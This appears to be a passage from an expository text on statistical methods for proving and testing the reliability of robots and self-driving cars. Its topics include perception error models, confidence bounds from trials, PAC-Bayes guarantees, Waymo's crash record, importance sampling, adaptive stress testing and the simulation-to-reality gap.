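The percentages in an error table are estimates, and a model that treats them as exact can give a wrong answer. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, using a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle only when an object-detection network, YOLO11, detects it. They used 181,000 data points to measure how often the network detected the obstacle at different distances. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times.

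A model that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals never gave a range that included the true crash rate. Adding the intervals helped only when the model divided the distance into narrow bands, because the detection rate also changes within a band. In a simpler test, Cleaveland and colleagues used an artificial detector that detects the obstacle 62 per cent of the time at 30 metres and 38 per cent at 40 metres. A single band from 30 to 40 metres would have an average of about 50 per cent, and more data would only narrow the interval around that misleading average. They therefore estimated how steeply the rate changes and widened each interval to match. Their ranges then contained the true crash rate for every band width they tried.

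Wide intervals and coarse grids, however, can make the guarantee too low to be useful, even for a robot that almost always succeeds. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, studied a simulated robot that heads for a waypoint with a noisy estimate of its position. With square cells 1 unit wide, PRISM could guarantee only a 0.036 chance of success. With cells half as wide, the guarantee for the same robot was 0.9998. Finer grids need more data and more computing, and computing was already a limit on Păsăreanu and colleagues' small taxiing model. PRISM analysed 30 steps with fixed probabilities in less than a tenth of a second, but the tool for confidence intervals could not get beyond 4 steps in two hours.

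An interval accounts for having too little data, but only if the data come from the right environment. In another test, Peper and colleagues calculated that their robot's chance of success was at least 0.58, but it succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of runs when they shifted its estimates of the waypoint by 3 units. To detect such changes, they proposed collecting some data in the new environment and calculating how likely the error rates there are to fall within the model's intervals. This measure fell to zero in all ten shifted environments, but even the smallest of those shifts cut the success rate to about half. They did not include milder shifts, which would have been harder to detect.

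### Braking by camera, in every case

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) contains the most complete proofs so far for a robot with a camera. Its main test case is also a car that must stop before an obstacle. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and another sets the brakes. The system has only two variables, distance and speed, whose range of values the researchers divided into 10,000 cells.

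With greyscale images from a generative network, an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. The new procedure decided every cell. It first simulates many runs from each cell to look for a crash, then tries forward and backward reachability where it found none. It proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash from each of the other 3,464. No controller could prevent some of these crashes. A car at 10 metres per second needs 6.3 metres to stop under the model's strongest braking, so it will crash if it starts any closer. The proofs took 1,043 hours, or about six weeks, of computing time on a high-end graphics processor, nearly all of it on the cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

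For colour images, the team built a new network to stand in for the camera, with physical quantities such as the lighting as its extra inputs. The extra inputs of a generative adversarial network have no physical meaning, so a proof that covers all their values from −0.8 to 0.8 doesn't show which weather or lighting it covers. The new proof covers every image that the new network can produce within stated ranges of its physical inputs. It allows the lighting to change completely between one image and the next, which makes the proof harder than it needs to be but errs on the safe side. In 550 hours the procedure proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes from 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 were still unanalysed, and the team expects the full set to take about 3,600 hours.

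Akinwande and colleagues state that nothing formally connects their stand-in to a real camera. They trained the stand-in on images from a driving simulator and measured how closely it reproduced other images from the same simulator. The car could therefore fail on a real street even if the proof is correct.

The colour result also depends on a simplified perception network, whose distance estimates are off by 0.38 metres on average. The network originally released with the benchmark has an average error of 0.17 metres. It uses *attention*, a mechanism that weighs different parts of an image against each other. But in about 10 hours of computing, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simplified network and 10 with the original. For now, a manufacturer might have to use a less accurate network to be able to prove its safety.

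## What a limited number of trials can prove

A proof about a model is of little use if the model is wrong, and the proofs for camera-guided vehicles rely on neural networks that only imitate a camera. Testers can do without a model by treating the robot as a *black box*. They run it many times, count the successes and calculate how low its true success rate could be. The calculation is the same whether three simple behaviours or a large neural network controls the robot. But the trials have to resemble the mission, and a few trials support only a modest claim.

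### Runs without a failure

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A robot with a 90 per cent success rate has a 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047 chance of completing 29 runs without a failure. If testers see 29 successes, then either the true rate is above 90 per cent or they have seen something with less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The 95 per cent lower bound is the rate at which a flawless record would have exactly that chance:

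pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For a large n, the bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n. Showing a 99 per cent success rate therefore takes about 300 flawless runs, or 299 by the exact formula. Failures raise the number:

| Success rate to be shown | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
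| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023), in *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*, applied the zero-failure bound to programs that a language model had helped to assemble. ChatGPT built a search program for a simulated robot from two ready-made actions, inspecting the neighbouring cells and driving to a chosen cell. The robot had to find one of three goals in a 10 × 10 grid with 30 obstacles, then shuttle between the goal and its starting point five times. It succeeded in all 100 randomly generated grids, so the team concluded with 99.4 per cent confidence that it would succeed in at least 95 per cent of such grids. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the same runs support a success rate of at least 97 per cent.

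The program then succeeded in 2,000 more grids, which by themselves support a lower bound of 99.85 per cent on its success rate. The first bound was correct but far below what the program could do. This often happens with bounds from trials without failures, because they rule out lower success rates and do not estimate the true one.

The team also tested a real robot arm that scooped sand from one container into another. The language model helped a user choose a position from which the arm's camera could see both containers. Before each scoop, someone placed the containers at a distance that a computer had picked at random. The arm succeeded in all 59 trials, just enough to claim a success rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. However, the formal condition for success was that the program finished with the arm close to its starting position. It did not specify how much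 sand had to reach the second container.

A zero-failure test can also often fail good robots. An arm that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has only a 55 per cent chance of passing a 59-run test. Developers may be tempted to adjust something after a failure and start again, which undermines the guarantee. If the true success rate is 95 per cent and the adjustments make no difference, the chance of passing is 5 per cent in one attempt, but the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 39 per cent.

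### When some runs fail

With k successes in n runs, the exact lower bound is the success rate L at which a result at least this good would have a 5 per cent chance:

Σ (n choose i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from k to n

If k = n, this becomes Lⁿ = 0.05, the zero-failure formula. To get an upper limit as well, testers allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, which gives the Clopper–Pearson interval.

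The robot in Lyons and Arkin's search experiment succeeded in 88 of 106 runs, which puts the exact lower bound on its success rate at about 76 per cent. If its true rate is 83 per cent, it would need roughly 480 runs to have even a 50 per cent chance of showing that it meets an 80 per cent threshold. A model's prediction can allow an earlier decision, but only by assuming things that the trials would have tested.

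### Which runs count as separate trials

Multiplying p by itself n times assumes that the runs are independent and that p is the same in each. Statisticians call such trials *independent and identically distributed*. Benton and colleagues assumed, for instance, that errors in placing the containers by hand in different runs were unrelated. If nobody had refilled the first container, its sand level would have fallen steadily, and later runs would have differed from earlier ones.

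Repeated runs in the same place can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a robot completes 100 flawless runs, ten in each of ten rooms, and success depends entirely on the room. The testers then have ten independent results, not 100, and the lower bound on the chance of success in a new room is 74 per cent instead of 97.

Like the success rate in the search experiment, the bound is an average over the situations the testers sampled. For the basement mission, the operators can run trials only in other basements. Their results apply to the target building if it is, in effect, another random draw from the same collection, which is unlikely when an enemy chooses the building.

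### Guarantees from the training environments

The binomial formulas apply only if testers settle on the program before the trials. Training runs don't meet this condition, because training adjusts the policy to the environments used for practice. A drone that has practised on 1,000 obstacle courses may do well on those courses and badly on new ones. Engineers can keep some courses back for a test, or they can use *PAC-Bayes* theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to calculate a guarantee from the training courses. The calculation includes a penalty that depends on how much the training changed the policy.

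Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the theory to robots. Engineers choose a probability distribution over policies, P₀, before they look at any course. Training turns it into another distribution, P, and the robot picks its policy at random from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training courses,

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

C(P) is the average cost on new courses, and Ĉ(P) is the average cost on the training courses. If a crash has a cost of 1 and a safe flight has a cost of 0, both averages are crash rates. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from P₀. A policy that memorised each course would be far from P₀, so its penalty would be large.

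Suppose N is 1,000, δ is 0.05, and the drone crashes on 5 per cent of its training courses. If the divergence is 5, the penalty is 0.078, and the drone will avoid a crash on at least 87 per cent of new courses. If the divergence is 50, the guarantee falls to 78 per cent. A tighter form of the theorem, which the team used for its published figures, raises the two guarantees to 91 and 84 per cent.

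The theorem requires the training courses to be independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, although nobody has to describe that distribution. The engineers must also be able to calculate the cost of any policy on every training course, usually by simulation.

With 1,000 training courses, the researchers guaranteed that a simulated ground robot would avoid collisions on at least 87.9 per cent of new courses. With 2,000 training objects, they guaranteed that a simulated arm would grasp at least 70.6 per cent of new ones. For a small drone, the guarantee was 88.6 per cent, and the real drone completed 18 of 20 flights in a netted flying area. Those flights are encouraging but weak evidence, because 18 successes in 20 are compatible with true success rates from 68 to 99 per cent. The drone's training courses were simulated, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to real courses.

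The PAC-Bayes guarantee is also looser than one from a separate test. If a finished policy crashed on 50 of 1,000 courses it had never seen, the exact upper bound on its crash rate would be about 6.3 per cent. In the example with a divergence of 5, the tighter PAC-Bayes bound is 9.1 per cent. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when environments are scarce and engineers would rather train on all of them.

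### Error margins from held-out data

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin of error around a prediction, using data not used in training. The simplified network that Akinwande and colleagues verified misjudged a car's distance from an obstacle by 0.38 metres on average. To decide when the car should brake, a designer needs to know how often the error exceeds a metre, which an average does not show.

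To find a margin, engineers could drive the car towards obstacles 99 times, measure the true distance throughout, and record the largest error in each run. They then take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. Suppose it is 0.9 metres. On the next run, the error will stay within 0.9 metres from start to finish with probability at least 95 per cent.

Counting the next run, there are 100 errors. If all orders of the runs are equally likely, the new error has the same chance of having any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99. In general, with n calibration runs and an allowed error rate α, the margin is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This proof does not depend on how the network works or on the shape of the distribution of errors.

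The condition that all orders are equally likely is called *exchangeability*. Independent and identically distributed runs satisfy it, but successive images from one run do not, because their errors tend to be related. Each run therefore contributes only its largest error.

The closed loop adds a difficulty for robots. If engineers use the margin to make a car brake earlier, the car slows down in different places and its camera records different images. The errors measured with the old braking program are then no longer exchangeable with those made under the new one. The engineers have to recalibrate with the new program or show that the change makes no difference.

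The 95 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. In about one set in twenty, the margin is so small that the true coverage is below 91 per cent. Benton and colleagues use a theorem that avoids this by stating a separate confidence level. If each run gets a graded score, such as the robot's smallest distance from a wall, after 59 runs the testers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of future runs will score no worse than the worst of those 59.

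### Failures too rare to wait for

The 3/n rule also applies to time. If failures happen at random at a constant rate, testers need about 300 hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours. This is feasible for a warehouse robot, but aircraft have much stricter targets and so need much longer tests.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average. Stopping at the first failure would also leave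 a large chance of misjudging the system, so a proper test would take even longer.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined ways to shorten the test. One is to record how the failure rate drops as engineers fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

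Engineers can also run several separately written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 missions and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion missions. But the engineers would need evidence that the failures are independent, and measuring how often the programs fail together takes as much testing as before. The same problem arises with the backup robot in the basement.

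Testing is feasible if a system acts rarely and testers can check each action quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A robot's program reads its sensors many times a second, so testers can save little time this way.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made similar calculations for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

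Even a much safer fleet could fail this test. If driverless cars had one-fifth of the human death rate, they would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed to show an improvement when some failures occur. For a fleet that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating this takes:

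| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 65 million |

They concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them. A reply on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Its writer and colleagues instead ask how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already have, for example from the car's design and earlier tests.

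The conclusion someone should draw from a trial depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a car's death rate is either 0.2 or 2 per 100 million miles, and the car drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who initially gave the lower rate a 90 per cent chance should now give it 98 per cent, while someone who initially gave it 10 per cent should now give it only 40 per cent. The reply accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

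### What 271 million driverless miles show

Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By the end of June 2026, its successor Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, almost exactly the distance that they had calculated for deaths. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its published reductions imply these totals:

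| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The evidence for fewer injuries is strong. Waymo needed far fewer miles to show an 82 per cent reduction than it would have needed to show the 20 per cent reduction in Kalra and Paddock's example. The reduction in serious crashes is also large, but it is based on only about three events. An exact interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent, even assuming no error in the human figure.

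The record does not yet show whether Waymo's vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with none would barely show a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

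With so many injury crashes, the quality of the comparison matters more than the number of miles. Many human drivers do not report minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the expected number of injury crashes minus the actual number, assuming one injured person per crash, so it depends on the same correction.

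The miles are not identically distributed either. Human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates, but 2.0 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts the human figures for location but not for time of day. It excludes motorways from the comparison, and its cities get little or no snow. Analysts also object that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The total combines many versions of the software, so it describes the service over several years rather than the current version.

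A crash count does not show what caused the crashes. When Waymo had driven 96 million miles, the newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious recent crashes. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin when a car's front wheel came off, a mechanical failure rather than a driving error. Counting it in a comparison with human drivers is fair, because the human figures also include crashes regardless of fault, but more training of the driving software would not have prevented it.

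All this evidence also came after the cars were on the road. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a new version is ready, and later checks those decisions against the crash record.

### How researchers test learned robots

Developers of general-purpose robots have much less data. Their policies learn from human demonstrations to fold towels, clear up spills or move food around a kitchen. Trials take time because someone has to put the objects back after each one, and large networks can be slow to choose each movement. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically run only 10 to 60 trials in each setting.

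In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a red towel. Early in training, its policy succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 trials, and a later version succeeded in 92 per cent. The exact lower confidence bound on the later version's success rate is 83 per cent, which would meet a threshold of 80 per cent. But the 50 trials consisted of five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times. They show how reliably the robot folds the towel from those five arrangements, but provide much less evidence about how reliably it would do so from others.

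Changing the objects can have a large effect on a robot's success rate. Another policy cleaned up a spill in 80 per cent of 50 trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, which resembled its training examples. With a checked towel and a tall cyan mug, it succeeded in 28 per cent. The first figure alone would therefore be a poor guide to the robot's performance in a kitchen with different towels and mugs.

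Smaller differences are hard to detect. The team also tested Octo and OpenVLA, two publicly available models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In 100 trials each of putting a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen, one model succeeded 68 times and the other 76 times, and no valid test could establish which was better. If those were the true success rates, detecting the difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 390 trials per model. A comparison of one model in two settings, one of which had stray objects more often, was also inconclusive, with success rates of 59 and 68 per cent.

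### Stopping a test early

With an ordinary statistical test, it is a mistake to run more trials because the first 50 gave no clear result. Such a test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference that does not exist, but only if the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance and analyses the results once. Analysing them at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance to about 14 per cent.

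*Sequential tests* let the tester check the results repeatedly as runs accumulate. One kind works like a bet against the claim that the robot's success rate is 80 per cent or lower. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1875 after each success and by 0.25 after each failure. If the true rate is 80 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. If it reaches 20, the tester can stop and reject the claim with 95 per cent confidence. This takes 18 runs if the robot never fails, and each failure adds about eight to the number of successes needed.

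That is slightly longer than the 14 flawless runs in the fixed test, but one failure does not end the attempt, and the researcher does not have to choose the number of runs in advance. Snyder and colleagues found that tests with no upper limit on the number of trials waste some of their evidence when only a few trials are possible. In their test, STEP, the researcher sets a maximum. A computer works out, for every possible pair of success counts after each trial, whether to declare a winner or continue. STEP spreads the permitted 5 per cent chance of error evenly over the trials up to the maximum.

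With a maximum of 50 trials per policy, STEP identified the better towel-folding policy after 19. It detected the effect of the new towel and mug after 8. In simulated comparisons, it needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods. For the carrot task, it reached its limit of 100 trials without a decision.

Scoring each trial only as a pass or fail also discards information. A robot that drops the carrot beside the plate has done better than one that never finds it, but both count as failures. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores and applies it to robot trials from RoboArena, which gathers real-world trials from many contributors, and from a study called LBM 1.0. Each test could use up to 1,000 trials, but the average comparison needed far fewer.

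Comparing many policies, like checking results repeatedly, increases the chance of a false result. Ten equally good policies make 45 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false difference, about two of the 45 will show one on average. *Beyond Binary Success* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the comparisons. With 45 pairs, each comparison is allowed about a 0.1 per cent chance of a false result, so it needs stronger evidence and usually more trials.

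## Using simulation to find and count failures

Real trials are too slow to reveal rare failures, but a computer can simulate thousands of missions overnight, and a simulated crash harms nobody. Testers use simulation to find failures so that engineers can fix their causes, or to estimate how often the robot will fail in use. A good search creates unusual conditions, so its runs can end in a crash far more often than real missions do.

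An inaccurate simulator also does less harm when engineers search for failures than when they estimate a failure rate. If a simulated robot hits a wall, they can recreate the situation with a real robot and dismiss the failure as a false alarm if the real robot doesn't hit the wall. They can't check an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by recreating one situation. But a search can still miss real failures if the simulator can't produce them.

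### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is *Monte Carlo* simulation. The tester draws the conditions of each run at random, as often as they would occur in use, and counts the failures. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of runs this takes. If the true failure probability is p, the standard error of the estimate after N runs, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(Np). Getting it down to a fraction ε therefore takes

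N ≈ 1/(p × ε²)

For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and an error of 10 per cent, N is 10,000 × 100, or a million runs. About 100 end in failure, and the other 999,900 add almost nothing to the precision of the estimate. If each run takes a minute, a single computer needs nearly two years.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and weighting each run to compensate. Suppose a robot meets a patch of oil on one mission in 1,000. It crashes on 10 per cent of those missions and never crashes otherwise, so its crash rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester knows how common oil is but not how often it makes the robot crash.

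The tester simulates oil in half of the runs instead of one in 1,000. Each run's weight is the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation. A run with oil has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a run without oil has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. The estimate adds up the weights of the runs that crashed and divides by the total number of runs:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ

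Here xᵢ stands for the conditions in run i, p is their real probability, q is their probability in the simulation, and cᵢ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have oil and about 50 of those crash, which gives 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate. Estimating this rate to within 10 per cent takes about 1,900 runs instead of a million.

The method can fail badly if the tester overlooks a cause of failure. Suppose low sunlight also dazzles the robot's camera on one mission in 1,000, and the robot then crashes 30 per cent of the time. Its true crash rate is about 4 in 10,000. A tester who doesn't know about the glare leaves it at its natural frequency and again simulates oil in half of the runs. There is a 75 per cent chance that none of the 1,900 runs includes a crash caused by glare on a clean floor. In that case the estimate is still about 1 in 10,000,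 with an apparent error of about 10 per cent, although the true rate is four times as high. If one such crash occurs, its weight of about 2 pushes the estimate above 11 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but a tester normally runs it only once.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proved that the usual checks may not reveal when sampling has missed some of the failures. In its example, failures occur at both ends of a bell curve, but the tester samples around only one end. The estimate settles on the probability of failure at that end alone, and the small spread of the results makes it look accurate.

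To solve this, they train a neural network on a first batch of runs to mark out the conditions that might cause failure. They set it to mark too many conditions rather than too few, then sample around all the most likely points in the marked region. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate instead of a direct estimate. The method assumes that if some conditions cause a failure, more extreme ones do too. A robot that gets lost in dim light but switches on a lamp in darkness would break that assumption.

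### Estimating danger on a motorway

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a simulation of a self-driving car among five other vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained a model of human drivers on public recordings of traffic there. They counted a run as dangerous if the car's *time to collision*, the time until it would hit something if no vehicle changed speed or direction, fell below a threshold.

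Nobody knew beforehand which conditions were dangerous, so the team used the *cross-entropy method* to find them. It simulates a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous few, adjusts the sampling distribution to make similar runs more common, and repeats. Under the resulting distribution, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove about 20 per cent faster.

For a car that steered by laser, only two of 100,000 plain runs were dangerous at the strictest threshold, which gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 14. The same number of importance-sampled runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 9. Running 1.3 million plain runs gave 12 per million with a standard error of 3.

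O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation, but that figure excludes the runs used to find the sampling distribution. For the laser-guided car, the search took 100 batches of 5,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs, including the search, for plain simulation would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half that of importance sampling. The method did save runs for a car that steered by camera. The search took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 more gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for 50,000 plain runs.

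### Searching for the likeliest failure

To fix a system, engineers need examples of failures that could plausibly happen, rather than a failure rate. A simulated car can always be made to crash by having another driver swerve into it at the last moment, but engineers learn little from that crash. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe how it works in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

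A search algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, and learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance. At the end, the algorithm gets a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to how far the system was from failing if it didn't. The penalty guides the search towards near misses and then failures.

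Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total. Suppose a robot crashes if its wheels slip three times in a row, with probability 0.1 each time, or if its camera cuts out once, with probability 0.005. The three slips total 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9, and the camera fault totals ln 0.005 = −5.3. The search should settle on the camera fault, which is five times as likely.

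Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They ran 2,000 simulations of each of 100 encounters between two aircraft, letting the algorithm choose the pilots' manoeuvres. In 18 of the encounters, the algorithm brought the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation found no such case in the same computing time.

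One of these near misses happened because the aircraft passed through the same altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and flew at the same climb rate, so they never separated. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

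In almost six million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near miss in about 1.7 per 10,000. The 18 per cent found in the search is roughly a thousand times that share and is not a collision risk.

For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near miss was impossible or the algorithm had failed to find one. The search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and it can alter only what the tester allows. In these tests, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near miss caused by a false altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the warning.

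A search can also keep finding the same kind of failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. A car cut in front of the truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random runs. Adaptive stress testing, once trained, made it crash in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs, but the crashes followed similar patterns and needed very unlikely errors.

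The team also trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of errors. They repeatedly retrained it on the 30 per cent of sequences that brought the truck closest to a crash. The resulting sequences caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but these were more varied and far more likely to happen. The truck could not have braked in time in four of them, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

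They assumed the sensor errors instead of measuring them on a real sensor. The assumed errors were independent and followed a normal distribution whose spread grew with distance, and they treated this as the worst performance a sensor would be allowed. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument accounts for the size of the errors but not their pattern over time. A sensor that places the car two metres too far away for several seconds may do more harm than independent errors of the same size.

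### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

All these figures describe simulated vehicles. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the world. It can come from many sources, including incorrect friction values and unrealistic images. Calibration, which Lyons and Arkin's team used for their robot models, reduces the gap but does not show how much remains.

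In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) put an upper limit on the gap by comparing robot and simulator directly. They start both in the same state, give both the same command, and measure the distance between them a moment later. They repeat this N times and keep the largest distance, Λ. The arithmetic is the same as for a series of flawless trials, so 299 comparisons give 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of new distances will be no larger than Λ.

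They then test the controller in simulation with a random disturbance of up to Λ added at every step. They tried this with small wheeled robots and a four-legged one, modelling each as a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns. Controllers that passed in simulation also steered the real robots through randomly arranged courses without further adjustment.

The bound assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed distribution of states and commands, and it applies only to that distribution. Comparisons made on a dry laboratory floor do not bound the gap in a wet basement. The gap may also be larger for a new controller that turns more sharply than the one used in the comparisons.

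Each comparison also covers only one step, which for the four-legged robot lasted a tenth of a second. A 60-second mission has 600 steps, so if 1 per cent of steps exceed Λ, the average mission will have about six such steps. To be sure that all 600 steps stay within Λ on 95 per cent of missions, without assuming that steps are independent, the engineers would need about 36,000 comparisons. Comparing whole missions avoids this problem, but each comparison requires a full run of the real robot.

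The random disturbances can also be too mild, even if Λ is correct. Akella and colleagues draw a new disturbance at every step, which leaves out steady errors such as the drift from a flat tyre.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Paired runs can also correct a simulated success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. The tester simulates the robot in a large number of environments, N, and runs it both in simulation and for real in a smaller number, n. In its simplest form, the estimate is

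μ = (1/N) × Σ fⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers the extra simulations, where fⱼ is the simulated score in environment j. The second covers the paired runs, where yᵢ is the real score and fᵢ the simulated one. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 extra simulations. In 60 paired environments, it succeeds 78 per cent of the time in simulation and 65 per cent in reality. The simulator overestimates success by 13 percentage points in the paired environments, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 13 = 67 per cent.

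If the paired and extra environments are random draws from the same collection, the estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor, though a poor simulator makes it less precise. With enough extra simulations, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences yᵢ − fᵢ, so simulation helps only if these vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores are equally variable and have correlation ρ, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the real scores, so simulation helps only if ρ is above 0.5.

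Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. They gave it about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Results for 60 real objects gave a confidence interval 0.187 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16, a precision that would otherwise have required more real trials. The simulation reduced the number needed by over 25 per cent. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72.

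For a more general policy called π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20 per cent. When the team left out the hardest starting position, the robot did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to about zero, and there was no saving.

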